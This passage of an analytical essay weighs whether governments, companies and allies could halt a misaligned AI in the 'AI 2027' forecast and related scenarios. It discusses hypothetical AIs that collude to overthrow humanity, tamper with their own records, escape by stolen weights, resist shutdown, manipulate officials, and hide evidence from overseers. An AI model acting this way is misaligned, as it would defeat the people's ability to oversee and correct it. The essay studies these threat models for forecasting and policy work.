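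The calculation assumes that the competitor gets factories. In the race ending, OpenBrain's AI runs the American special economic zones and supplies the military. A company shut out of both would have almost no robots, however good its research. The White House's plan to seize competitors' datacenters would also raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, out of the 70% that all American companies hold. Davidson saw the physical delays as a reason to oppose merging AI projects, because with those delays, one company that solved alignment might be enough to protect everyone.

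Gatlen also found an inconsistency in how AI 2027 treats China. If a lead of a few months is decisive, DeepCent should matter as little as the trailing American companies. Yet it is three months behind in November 2027, and its AI still gets a share of the final bargain. The most likely explanation is that DeepCent has a government behind it, with an army, factories and nuclear weapons, so OpenBrain cannot buy it or have its datacenters seized. But this supports Davidson, because a weaker AI can then remain important as long as someone with physical power protects it.

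American competitors could have some protection too. Gatlen expects the political influence of Google, Meta and xAI to deter any president from handing the whole field to one company. In the scenario, however, the trailing companies' influence is too weak to get OpenBrain regulated in July 2027.

### Whether misaligned AIs would join forces

Several powerful AIs might survive into 2028 and all be misaligned. Finnveden expects they would then cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asked why none of them would side with humans instead, since a single defector could expose the others and humans can openly offer it a reward. Another commenter, GideonF, gave an example with three AIs. An equal split would give each a third of everything, but one might get 80% by helping humanity defeat the other two.

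Finnveden favors offering AIs such deals but would not rely on them. AIs spread throughout the economy would probably find ways to communicate. People are unlikely to offer AIs a large share of all future resources. Once AIs became capable enough, people could no longer tell which AI's accusations were true.

Davidson thought humans had an advantage in making promises because they have courts and contracts they intend to keep using. AIs plotting to lie and break the law would have less reason to trust one another. Revolutionaries, for example, often turn on their allies after winning. Humans might also not need to offer much. An AI that gained little from each additional planet would accept far less than 80%, and a few people could make the offer without consulting the rest of humanity.

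Finnveden agreed about the price but doubted that a few people could make the deal alone, because they could not give an AI lasting legal rights without a government's help. An AI that wanted little might still settle for a large bitcoin wallet. Finnveden put the chance that people would make generous offers at less than 50%, even if those offers would prevent a takeover. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making useful deals, but thought humans might well not.

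Thane Ruthenis, another participant, rejected the whole approach, arguing that people cannot verify or enforce an agreement with a superintelligence. In Ruthenis's view, it would betray people when they stopped being useful, and it would rig any tools it gave them for checking its promises.

Deals between AIs have similar problems. DeepCent's AI would have to trust a much more intelligent Agent-5 to be honest about the successor the two were designing together. They would also have to combine their values, and Gatlen gives a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year just to extract and transplant its own values accurately.

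Gatlen suggests that a lottery might suit the two AIs better. Suppose that a fight would destroy both AIs half the time, with Agent-5 winning 40% of the time and DeepCent's AI 10%. Both would prefer a lottery that gives Agent-5 an 80% chance of survival and DeepCent's AI 20%, since that doubles each one's chances. But no third party could make the loser delete itself.

AI 2027 has a partial answer to the enforcement problem. Both countries replace their AIs with Consensus-1 in stages. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs Consensus-1, along with everything the other side has. This deters cheating late in the replacement but not at the beginning, when almost nothing runs the new AI. The plan also requires both AIs to know how to build a successor with exactly the goals they agreed on.

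Collusion between AIs is therefore far from certain, but a defector would help only if the right people believed it. In the scenario's early 2028, DeepCent's AI is the only one that really understands what Agent-5 is doing. If it exposed the plot, a Chinese AI would be telling Washington, in the middle of an arms race, that America's best AI was a traitor. Kokotajlo thinks American leaders would not trust a DeepCent system to analyze Agent-5's advice, and they would have good reason not to.

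### A scenario with two close competitors

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, the authors' organization, explored what closer competition might change in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* The scenario's two main premises are that two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only one month behind OpenBrain, and that Agent-4 resists being shut down. Its author, who worked with Lifland and Kokotajlo, also made alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and the AIs more manipulative, so competition alone does not account for the result.

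The companies release powerful AIs early because they need money to keep up with each other. In the spring of 2027, a NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. NeuroMorph finds that its model knew about the danger. After protests, Congress requires AI companies to give their models to the Department of Energy for testing.

When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, the public is already frightened and wants action. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the President has Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, but the government concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned. The President orders it shut down and later gives most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

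This reversal, which critics expect, does not end the danger. Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and formed an alliance with DeepCent's AI. In November it publishes its weights (the numbers that make up a model) and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it. In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacenter in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the United States continues developing AI.

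Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chances of taking over at only 10%, so they offer to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 reports the offer to the White House, which accepts. A public treaty then shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months, and humanity survives.

Competition saves humanity in this story because one of the competitors happens to be trustworthy. Elara-3 gives the government a second opinion on Agent-4 and a replacement for it. The author admits to being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. If Elara-3 were also misaligned, the story would end as Finnveden fears, with three AIs dividing the universe and no one representing people.

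Division among states helps Agent-4, because countries that distrust Washington give it computing power and control of weapons after America has switched it off. Power still concentrates quickly in this scenario, as three American companies become one by November. Kokotajlo called the sequence "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", and thought the United States might instead have kept racing or ended up in a world war.

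### The gaps between companies in late 2026

By public measures, the leading American companies are closer together than in AI 2027. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's best model 50. Three weeks later, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with another Google model at 60.

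Which company leads also depends on the test. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives OpenAI's model 166 and Anthropic's 164 on a general index from the research institute Epoch AI, with Anthropic ahead in programming. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design and finance, but finds it poor at software engineering. On these results, no company leads by anything like three to nine months, and the one-month gaps of the later scenario are a better match.

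Real Chinese companies are further behind than DeepCent is in AI 2027. The best models with publicly available weights, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. DeepCent is two months behind, with the help of a stolen model.

The leading company may be further ahead of its rivals than public scores show. In AI 2027, OpenBrain pulls ahead using models it keeps to itself, and outsiders would be slow to notice if a real company did the same. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days.

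Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is already progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times. If progress doubled at Anthropic, a competitor that started level and kept to the old pace would be six months of ordinary progress behind after six months. If the competitor's own AIs sped it up equally, the gap would stay small.

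Leading companies have also shown some willingness to slow down. According to news reports collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), in late November Anthropic delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, while OpenAI called for a slower pace without committing to anything specific. OpenBrain takes no such step in the race ending. But a company with the one-month lead of the later scenario could wait two weeks without falling behind.

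### What allied governments could do

America's allies control parts of the AI chip supply chain. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. In AI 2027, Taiwan still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips in August 2027. If the Dutch and Taiwanese governments stopped exports, OpenBrain could not expand as planned, and the robot factories of 2028 would be short of chips. Like a court order against the factories, an embargo could postpone the physical point of no return, but Agent-5 would keep running on the chips it already had.

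The United States could also retaliate. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes an American-Chinese arms race in which European spies discover a secret US government AI project. The president of the European Commission publicly condemns the race, but the protest dies down after the United States threatens to withdraw its AI products from Europe. European leaders also need what remains of American support for Ukraine. In AI 2027, allies would be even more dependent on the United States by late 2028, when Agent-5 is transforming the economy.

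A government with American datacenters on its territory could cut their power or insist on inspecting them. That would matter most if a large part of Agent-5 ran abroad, which AI 2027 gives no reason to assume. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, American dominance of the world's AI infrastructure would help Washington restrict other countries' access to advanced AI. Foreign governments could also refuse land for the special economic zones of 2029. AI 2027 predicts few refusals, because early investors in the zones have become trillionaires.

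Intelligence about OpenBrain's models would help allies only if they got it early. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release outside the company, so the British know nothing about models used only internally. In August 2027 the US government gives its closest intelligence partners limited access to Agent-3. They learn about Agent-4 from the newspapers in October, and they hold summits to demand a pause too late to affect the committee's vote.

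A vote on the Oversight Committee would have been more useful. In the later scenario with close competitors, the United States offers its closest allies seats with a say in certain high-stakes decisions. If three allied members had been on the committee in October 2027 of the race ending and had voted to stop Agent-4, the 6–4 vote to continue would have become a 7–6 vote to stop. But the United States makes this offer only after Agent-4 has escaped, when Washington needs other countries to refuse to host the AI.

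### What China could do

China has more means of forcing a halt than any American ally, but in the race ending it tries only diplomacy. Its first approach, in August 2027, fails because American officials would rather extend their lead than negotiate. They recognize that large datacenters are hard to hide and that nuclear treaties offer a model for monitoring, but they also see new technical problems. In October, opponents of a pause tell the Oversight Committee that a last-minute treaty is an extreme and unlikely option.

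China's leader makes a much better offer in November, partly from fear that advanced AI would let the United States overthrow the Chinese government, and partly because Chinese safety researchers have made a frightening case that the AIs are misaligned. DeepCent is now three months behind, and China has about a tenth of the world's computing power. Agent-5 is showing the committee how it could win the arms race outright. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" The President agrees. The concessions look like a sign that China is about to lose, and only a president who feared the AI itself would be tempted by them.

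The arms-race scenario by Özcan and colleagues includes a similar refusal, but for a different reason. In July 2028 China proposes a pause on military AI, linked to its own actions around Taiwan. The United States declines because it has no reliable way to check compliance.

Real American institutions have made arguments that would support either refusal. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, and the Council on Foreign Relations expected a consensus that maximizing the American lead is a vital national interest. Neither addressed an offer made amid evidence that an American AI was scheming, but their arguments make the President's answer in the story believable.

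After a refusal, China could turn to sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would try to stop a rival that was approaching superintelligence. The state would start with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, might bomb the rival's datacenters. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and expected the threat of sabotage to discourage any country from racing for dominance.

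Cyberattacks achieve little in the published scenarios. In February 2027 of AI 2027, the United States attacks DeepCent, but China has cut its main computing site off from outside networks and suffers no serious damage. OpenBrain would be a harder target, with Agent-4 in charge of its security. Özcan and colleagues imagine an American cyberattack that knocks out much of the power at China's main AI site and delays work there by a month. China strikes back at the power grids near American datacenters, where backup generators limit the harm. These are informed guesses, not evidence, but they suggest that hackers could delay a well-protected project by weeks at most.

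Missile strikes could do more, but they would risk nuclear war. In AI 2027, the Pentagon draws up plans to strike Chinese datacenters, and hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, but neither government acts. Gatlen thinks DeepCent's AI could easily get China to threaten American AI companies or bomb their datacenters. In the scenario with close competitors, such threats do get the United States to negotiate, largely because Elara-3 advises the White House to take them seriously. In the race ending, Agent-5 would be advising the President, and it could recommend defying the threats or signing a treaty that left it in control.

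The race ending can explain why China holds back after early 2028, because by then DeepCent's AI has made its pact with Agent-5 and is urging Beijing to build weapons. AI 2027 does not explain why China holds back in the weeks before that. In November 2027 China's leader is afraid of misaligned AI, expects to lose the race and has just had an extraordinary offer turned down. Yet China never issues an ultimatum, even though the pact does not yet exist, American datacenters are still vulnerable to attack, and China has nuclear weapons to back up its demands.

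## The authors' case that no institution reverses in time

AI 2027 has no separate answer for each institution that might step in. Its authors rely on one argument and apply it to Congress, the armed forces, competing companies and foreign governments alike. By the time any of them has a strong reason to stop Agent-5, the people with the power to do so already trust it and see events largely through it. Some of the argument is in the scenario itself, and some is in comments that Kokotajlo wrote later. It has five premises:

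1. Leaders have already decided that the AI is safe.
2. The AI then supplies most of the information and advice they would need to change their minds.
3. Nothing goes wrong clearly enough to make them reconsider.
4. Competitors who might have offered a second opinion merge with the leader, work with it or go out of business.
5. Each month of good results raises the cost of stopping.

If these claims hold, nobody orders a shutdown until the AIs have enough robots and weapons to survive one. The AI Futures Project maintains that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, and it deliberately avoids claiming that an AI could talk anyone into anything. But the argument doesn't explain China's restraint in November 2027.

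### From the committee's vote to the 2029 deal

In November 2027 the Oversight Committee has to decide how much freedom to give Agent-5. AI 2027 says the members are easily persuaded to grant it because they "already decided things were probably fine months ago". The vote to keep Agent-4 was only a month earlier, but reluctance to reopen a decision is ordinary. To reverse course, the six members who won that vote would have to admit a grave mistake, and the quick fixes have removed the signs that worried the other four. Agent-5 also knows what evidence would make the committee stop and prevents it from appearing, while evidence in its favor arrives quickly and well presented.

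In December, Agent-5 is advising senior officials. It plays down arguments for anything that would hurt its interests, and it trades favors by telling one politician what another wants. Special copies handle classified material, so within a few months the system knows everything important happening in the government. Officials come to feel that losing it would be like losing their laptop and their best friend on the same day. They also have many other worries, such as the opposition party, unemployment and China.

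The generals are uncomfortable about taking people out of military decisions, but they give way in 2028 because of Agent-5's warnings about Chinese weapons. Beijing hears similar warnings about America, and both sets of warnings are partly self-fulfilling. Each country builds the weapons that the other's AI predicted, so a skeptical officer who checked Agent-5's claims a year later would find that they had been right.

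The special economic zones then give millions of people a financial interest in continuing. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in them, and workers who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay. Tax revenue rises as fast as the economy, and politicians spend it generously on people who have lost out. Voters would blame a president who closed the zones in late 2028 for the resulting crash, and they would not see the disaster that the closure had prevented.

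The 2029 deal is the oddest step because it includes the kind of withdrawal critics hope for. America replaces Agent-5 on all of its chips under international monitoring. The government can still remove its most important AI when it wants to, at least with that AI's cooperation. But the AIs proposed the replacement and designed the successor, and the humans who check the work rely on the AIs to understand it. By then people know they would lose a fight with the AIs, and each week without one reassures them.

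### The weakest premise

The easiest premise to doubt is that nothing goes clearly wrong. Once leaders trust Agent-5, it gets more access, which helps it keep their trust. But a clean record doesn't sustain itself in this way. Agent-5 has to maintain it every day, with 400,000 copies at work from the first month, and a single exposed lie could ruin it. In AI 2027, Agent-5 breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will notice. That caution doesn't prevent anyone from discovering the sabotage Agent-4 has already committed, some of which OpenBrain's researchers have partly detected.

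Lifland raised a related difficulty in the discussion of Buterin's essay that Kokotajlo hosted. The AIs need a way to check whether a successor shares their goals, and they have to keep it secret from people, who could use it on them. Lifland thought superintelligent AIs could probably do this, but that it might be a serious constraint for AIs only somewhat better than humans.

Tom Davidson, the Forethought researcher, suggested that OpenBrain's employees could test the AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive technologies and having human experts draw up their own list separately. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence that it was holding back. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could easily list ten reforms that would stop OpenAI from gaining unaccountable power, and OpenAI might be pursuing none of them, yet few people would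 take this as proof of bad intentions. Employees would have the same trouble distinguishing an AI with different priorities from one that was plotting against them.

Lukas Finnveden objected that OpenBrain's whole staff would have far more power over its AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded the point. He had been imagining a few suspicious junior employees under leaders who trusted Agent-5, and said a company where everyone distrusted it would be "a different situation". The test could therefore work before the leaders come to trust Agent-5, but would probably fail afterwards.

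Even an obvious accident might not be enough to stop the race. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting AI development, said in the same discussion that Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous. In the later scenario with close competitors, the hospital deaths lead Congress to act, but they occur before any AI has become Washington's adviser. By mid-2028 Agent-5 would be helping to investigate any accident and could blame a contractor or the Chinese. The premise that no institution reverses in time is therefore most vulnerable in the winter of 2027–28, when Agent-5 is new to the government and many officials still remember the leaked memo.

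### Why four chances may be worth little more than one

The AI Futures Project reasons that if three shocks each have a 30% chance of happening, at least one is likely. Critics can apply the same arithmetic to a reversal. Suppose that Congress, the courts, the armed forces and the civil service each have a 20% chance of stopping Agent-5 in 2028. The chance that all four fail is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, which leaves a 59% chance that at least one succeeds. A forecaster who considered each institution separately would predict that none of them acts, and the resulting story would probably be wrong.

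But these chances aren't independent, because the institutions share an adviser, so if one fails, the others are more likely to fail too. Suppose that Agent-5 hides the danger three times out of four, and nobody acts in those cases. In the remaining quarter, the institutions learn of the danger, and each has an 80% chance of stopping the race. Each one still has a 20% chance overall (0.25 × 0.8), but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 25%.

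| Assumption (illustrative numbers) | Chance that at least one of the four stops Agent-5 |
|---|---|
| 20% each, independent | 59% |
| 20% each, but only if the truth comes out, which has a 25% chance | 25% |
| 20% each, and all four act together or not at all | 20% |
| Independent, but Agent-5's advice cuts each chance to 5% | 19% |

The last row shows a separate problem. A real Agent-5 would be good at calming people down, so it would lower each institution's chance of acting as well as linking their decisions. The 59% is also too high because it counts every intervention as a success, when many of the measures open to courts and Congress would only delay the robot factories. If each institution had a 20% chance of acting and only half of such actions stopped the AI, the figure for independent institutions would be 34%.

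A shared adviser has one advantage for humanity. If proof emerged against Agent-5 that it could not explain away, all four institutions would learn of it at about the same time and could support each other. The number of institutions then matters less than the chance of such proof emerging, which again depends on Agent-5's clean record.

To be more independent, at least some of the institutions would need their own sources of information. A second AI from another company could be one, but Abram Demski warned in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. Their AIs might then have the same flaws. People who don't use Agent-5 at all would be a better safeguard if they could inspect datacenters and question employees themselves. Judges might not use Agent-5 for a while, since they are not among the officials who get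 direct access to it in December 2027.

Before Agent-5 exists, Congress could also pass a rule that shuts down any such system after six months unless a new vote renews it. Throughout the story, Agent-5 benefits because it keeps running when nobody decides anything. Under this rule, it would have to win a majority repeatedly, although an AI this popular might well do so.

### Kokotajlo's challenge to write a better story

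When critics describe a way out, Kokotajlo tends to ask them to write a scenario showing it. He asked Buterin to include a page on preparations that could begin today, and allowed an earlier turning point after which leaders never come to trust the AIs. He made a similar request to Davidson, for five pages, after Davidson argued that humans could make deals with a defecting AI.

The AI Futures Project also offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario and at least $250 to anyone who changes the authors' minds about an important forecast, according to its *About Us* page.

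Neither Buterin nor Davidson appears to have written the scenario that Kokotajlo asked for. Davidson continued the argument in the comments, where Finnveden said that a short story about humans making such deals would help make them seem more likely. Buterin contributed to a related project from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology. *Two new AI futures mapped out* announced the project's two scenarios for 2035, one of which follows Buterin's approach of decentralized, defensive development. Foresight offered that scenario as a starting point for critique. Imagining a world that takes this path is easier than explaining how to rescue a government that already trusts Agent-5.

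The challenge in its strictest form, a scenario in which the AIs win over the leaders and still lose, seems to remain unmet. Other published alternatives also avoid it. Yitzi's timeline postpones the intelligence explosion. In the scenario with close competitors, the President shuts down Agent-4 before it has won Washington's trust. The scenarios by Özcan and colleagues include futures in which AI capabilities level off.

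This counts only a little in Kokotajlo's favor. Writing a detailed scenario takes weeks, and critics may have other priorities. The format also favors his side. If a halt could come about in four different ways with a 20% chance each, a story about any one of them would look unlikely, even though a halt would be likelier than not. A convincing story of a reversal would also show only that a reversal is possible, and the race ending likewise shows only that a takeover is possible.

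Scenarios are much better at exposing missing steps. While planning their next one, the AI 2027 team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could fully automate programming. They then realized that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist, so they had to add a crash program earlier in the story to develop it. Kokotajlo expects Buterin's plan for defenses to have a similar gap. Critics could point to a gap in AI 2027 too, since it never explains why the August shutdown system goes unused.

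### What tabletop exercises can show

About 25 role-playing exercises informed AI 2027, and the AI Futures Project has now run the game more than 30 times in all. Each game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as congressional staff and journalists. Play begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen it. The organizers chose this date because they consider it the last point where their forecast is anywhere near robust.

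Most games end with superintelligence. In some of them governments are "asleep at the wheel" and let the leading company take power. But cyberattacks happen in every game, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have ended in a third world war. So players acting as governments are often more aggressive than the governments in the race ending, which stop resisting after December 2027. The AI Futures Project gives no figures for how often players halted development or whether a halt lasted. Max Harms, whose criticism of the scenario is discussed below, asked Kokotajlo to compile these statistics from his notes.

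In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes playing the AI in a game with about a dozen people. One played the US President and another played the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round covers a few months. Dice decide the AI's values, and Adler's roll produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Some games therefore have a much safer AI than others, so even a complete list of results would need to be sorted by how safe the AI was before anyone could compare it with the race ending.

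A participant in two later games reported opposite results. In one, the American government was much more worried and competent than the organizers expect it to be in reality, and humans won easily by agreeing on a long pause. In the other, China was the more worried and competent government, and the United States behaved as usual. The United States was winning, so China had little to offer it, and the AIs won easily. Missiles destroyed many of the world's datacenters during the game, but this did not save humanity. Two games are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that the American government's attitude before takeoff matters more than anything China does.

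Other groups have run comparable games. In Intelligence Rising, teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. A full session takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The game's facilitators drew lessons from 43 games over four years, but these mainly describe recurring patterns of play and don't include how often players stopped the race.

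In exercises run by the research organization RAND, players act as the President's senior national security advisers and recommend a response to an acute crisis involving advanced AI. RAND's report covers four runs of one such crisis, which is too few to estimate how often a government would choose a shutdown. The players also face an emergency that all of them can see, which officials in the race ending never do.

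A group of animal advocates adapted the AI 2027 game for their movement. At a session in Warsaw in September 2025, the 19 players found that the great powers' moves kept overriding everyone else's efforts and that mass protest struggled against government crackdowns, according to *AGI × Animals Wargame*. This slightly supports the view that public pressure would have little effect during an arms race. But the organizers wrote their own starting scenario and described their forecasting as amateur.

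Games like these can reveal options that a writer would miss and show how quickly a group under time pressure starts treating a race as inevitable, but they cannot provide reliable odds. Adler admits that a real superintelligence would plan better than any human player, so the games probably make the AI too weak. Players are also probably more suspicious than real officials would be, because they know the game is about dangerous AI and have not spent months relying on a brilliant assistant. The AI Futures Project sets the pace of progress and supplies the facilitator, so its exercises cannot independently confirm its assumptions.

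### Critics who think the scenario flatters governments

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks AI 2027 is too optimistic about institutions. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which represents only his own views, he calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and says the slowdown ending is full of "wildly optimistic miracles". In the slowdown ending, leaders take misalignment seriously and coordinate with each other. He doesn't expect real leaders to do either. He thinks Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would conclude that the AI needed better oversight, because they are used to managing people, and would not see that they had to build a fundamentally different kind of mind.

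Harms also expects far more warning signs than the scenario contains. In the summer of 2027, several Agent-3-level AIs would try to escape from their datacenters or lie to their operators, and almost nobody except alignment researchers would care. When the *New York Times* published the leaked memo, many respectable people would call it exaggerated. Harms is unimpressed by the share of Americans who name AI as the most important problem at that point, because 80% still do not and only 20% do.

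If Harms is right, the authors' argument doesn't need its weakest premise, that Agent-5 keeps a clean record, because leaders would already have learned to ignore inconclusive alarms. But even if leaders would probably ignore any given alarm, Harms may underestimate the effect of many. Each failure gives people another chance to react, and one especially frightening incident could be enough to change a president's mind.

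A less competent government could also stop an AI for bad reasons. Harms finds Trump "wildly unpredictable" and objects that the scenario's White House is sensible and listens to its advisers. Trump's order against Anthropic came from a dispute over contract terms, and a similar dispute with OpenBrain in early 2028 might lead the government to remove Agent-5 from its systems even if no one understood the danger.

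The AI Futures Project replied to Harms that the administration could take good advice on AI, since it had recently restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. The administration agreed to allow those sales again in July 2025, which weakens the example.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, asked why Agent-4 would let anyone stop it. In the slowdown ending, the committee locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and could have read the discussions leading up to this, yet it does nothing. Kokotajlo had considered this objection before publication and called it a good one. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but mediocre at office politics, or that the committee might have made its decision out of Agent-4's sight. He added that an earlier escape would have been very risky, and that if Agent-4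 could have talked its way out, the slowdown ending would be less plausible but the race ending would not be affected.

Harms expects Agent-4 to play a more active role. It will have read AI 2027, so it will know a committee might shut it down, and it will prepare by escaping and setting up systems that retaliate if anyone switches it off. It might also campaign to be recognized as a person. Countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia would then gladly host it in return for its help.

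These objections make a reversal in 2028 less likely. If Agent-4 can resist a shutdown in October 2027, it may become physically impossible to stop while stopping it is still politically possible, and a committee vote to do so would not be enough. But resisting would also weaken the AI's position. The four members who voted to stop Agent-4 lost because all the evidence was circumstantial, and catching it copying itself to a foreign server would have been conclusive.

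### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, a scenario in which governments do stop the race. It is a recommendation, whereas AI 2027 was a forecast. The United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, wrote in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that an intelligence explosion might take a year or two, and that even a nimble and competent government would have trouble responding in that time. The two countries therefore have to make their deal before takeoff.

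The two countries begin by taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They then track down existing chips through sales records and the power consumption of large datacenters, and move them to sites that both countries can inspect. By the plan's estimate, this would find 98.5% of the chips. A country that secretly used the remaining 1.5% to build a dangerous AI would need more than a decade, and the plan is meant to be complete before then. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop, which is too long for a government that starts looking for it in October 2027.

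Under the deal, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most gifted humans and spend years on alignment research. AIs from other companies and countries watch each system and report anything suspicious to people. This would give Washington the independent sources of information it lacks in the race ending. The safeguards on political advice are weaker. The hope is that trustworthy AI forecasters will help voters and politicians choose wisely, but if those forecasters shared a hidden flaw, the problem of a common adviser would return.

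Plan A also assumes good judgment that governments lack in AI 2027. Alexander says openly that America is wise in Plan A because the authors decided it would be, while China and other countries behave realistically. Discussing the plan with Axios, Kokotajlo said it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen. Semafor reported that some supporters of faster AI development have rejected the premise that superintelligence would destroy humanity.

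It is consistent to think that governments could adopt Plan A but would fail to stop Agent-5, because the second task is harder. Signing the deal before takeoff requires a president to resist human opposition from companies, voters and hawks. To reverse course in 2028, a president must also overrule Agent-5, the most capable adviser in history, which has a stake in the decision.

Even an early deal might not last. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, and that Russia suspended the last major arms control treaty with the United States in 2023, three years before it expired. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the plan's cautious decade as a way of "keeping the whole thing reversible". The authors would give up that reversibility around 2040. Once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they would give the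 AIs the final say over nuclear weapons, so that no human leader could start a war or stage a coup.

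## Whether institutions can act fast enough

Plan A expresses doubt that any government could react in time during takeoff, the period in which AI goes from matching human experts to far surpassing them. In AI 2027, takeoff lasts nine months. Agent-3 becomes a better programmer than the best human in March 2027, and by December OpenBrain has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every intellectual task.

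Each new AI also speeds up the research that produces the next one. The AI Futures Project expresses this speedup as a multiplier on algorithmic progress, which comes from better methods rather than more chips. At a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one month as it would otherwise make in ten.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's best AI can do | Pace of algorithmic progress |
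|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Assist human programmers | 1.5 times normal |
| January 2027 | Nearly match top experts at building and running experiments | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Program better than the best human | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Do most research without useful help from people | 10 times |
| August 2027 | Do the whole job of the best human AI researcher | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Surpass every human at AI research | About 50 times |
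| December 2027 | Surpass the best human at every intellectual task | Not given |

AI 2027 describes its pace of progress in 2027 as roughly its authors' median guess, and treats a pace up to about five times slower or faster as plausible. What takes a year in the story might therefore take five years, or about ten weeks.

### Court time and thinking time

In AI 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person by September 2027. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how slow a court would seem to them. The Pentagon notified the company on 5 March 2026 that it was a supply chain risk, and Judge Lin issued the injunction 21 days later, on 26 March, which is quick for a federal court. In 21 days, each copy of Agent-4 would do as much thinking as a person does in 1,050 days, or nearly three years. Lin's final ruling came 175 days after the notice, enough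 time for each copy to do about 24 years of human thinking.

Agent-5 would have even more time. In the first half of 2028, a century passes inside its collective, which is about 200 times the human pace, so Lin's three weeks would amount to more than eleven years for it.

The AI gains less than these numbers suggest. A lawyer with 24 years to prepare one case would run out of useful work early on, and the judge would still read the briefs no faster than usual. Most of what Agent-5 needs to take over also depends on things that don't speed up when it thinks faster.

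Building is the clearest example of work that takes time even with advanced AI. A modern car factory takes most of a year to produce its own weight in cars, and AI 2027 uses this as a reference point for its robot economy's doubling time of about a year. New medicines in the story pass through the Food and Drug Administration faster than ever, but still very slowly. Even in research, where OpenBrain's Agent-3 copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times in March 2027, the pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples, because ideas and experiments are bottlenecks.

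Human speed also limits persuasion. Agent-5 can talk to every senator at once and prepare for each conversation better than any lobbyist. But each conversation still takes up the senator's time, and a senator probably needs some weeks of good advice before trusting the adviser. The scenario allows a few months for Agent-5 to become a trusted adviser to most senior officials.

The chance of a reversal therefore depends on how much calendar time institutions have. AI 2027 leaves about two months between the Oversight Committee's vote in October and the political point of no return at the end of December. That window would last ten months, until August 2028, if everything ran five times slower, and only 12 days if everything ran five times faster.

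| Action | Time needed | Within 12 days? | Within 2 months? | Within 10 months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President orders agencies to stop using an AI | Hours (February 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Court grants a preliminary injunction | 21 days (Anthropic's California case) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trial court gives a final ruling | 175 days (same case) | No | No | Yes |
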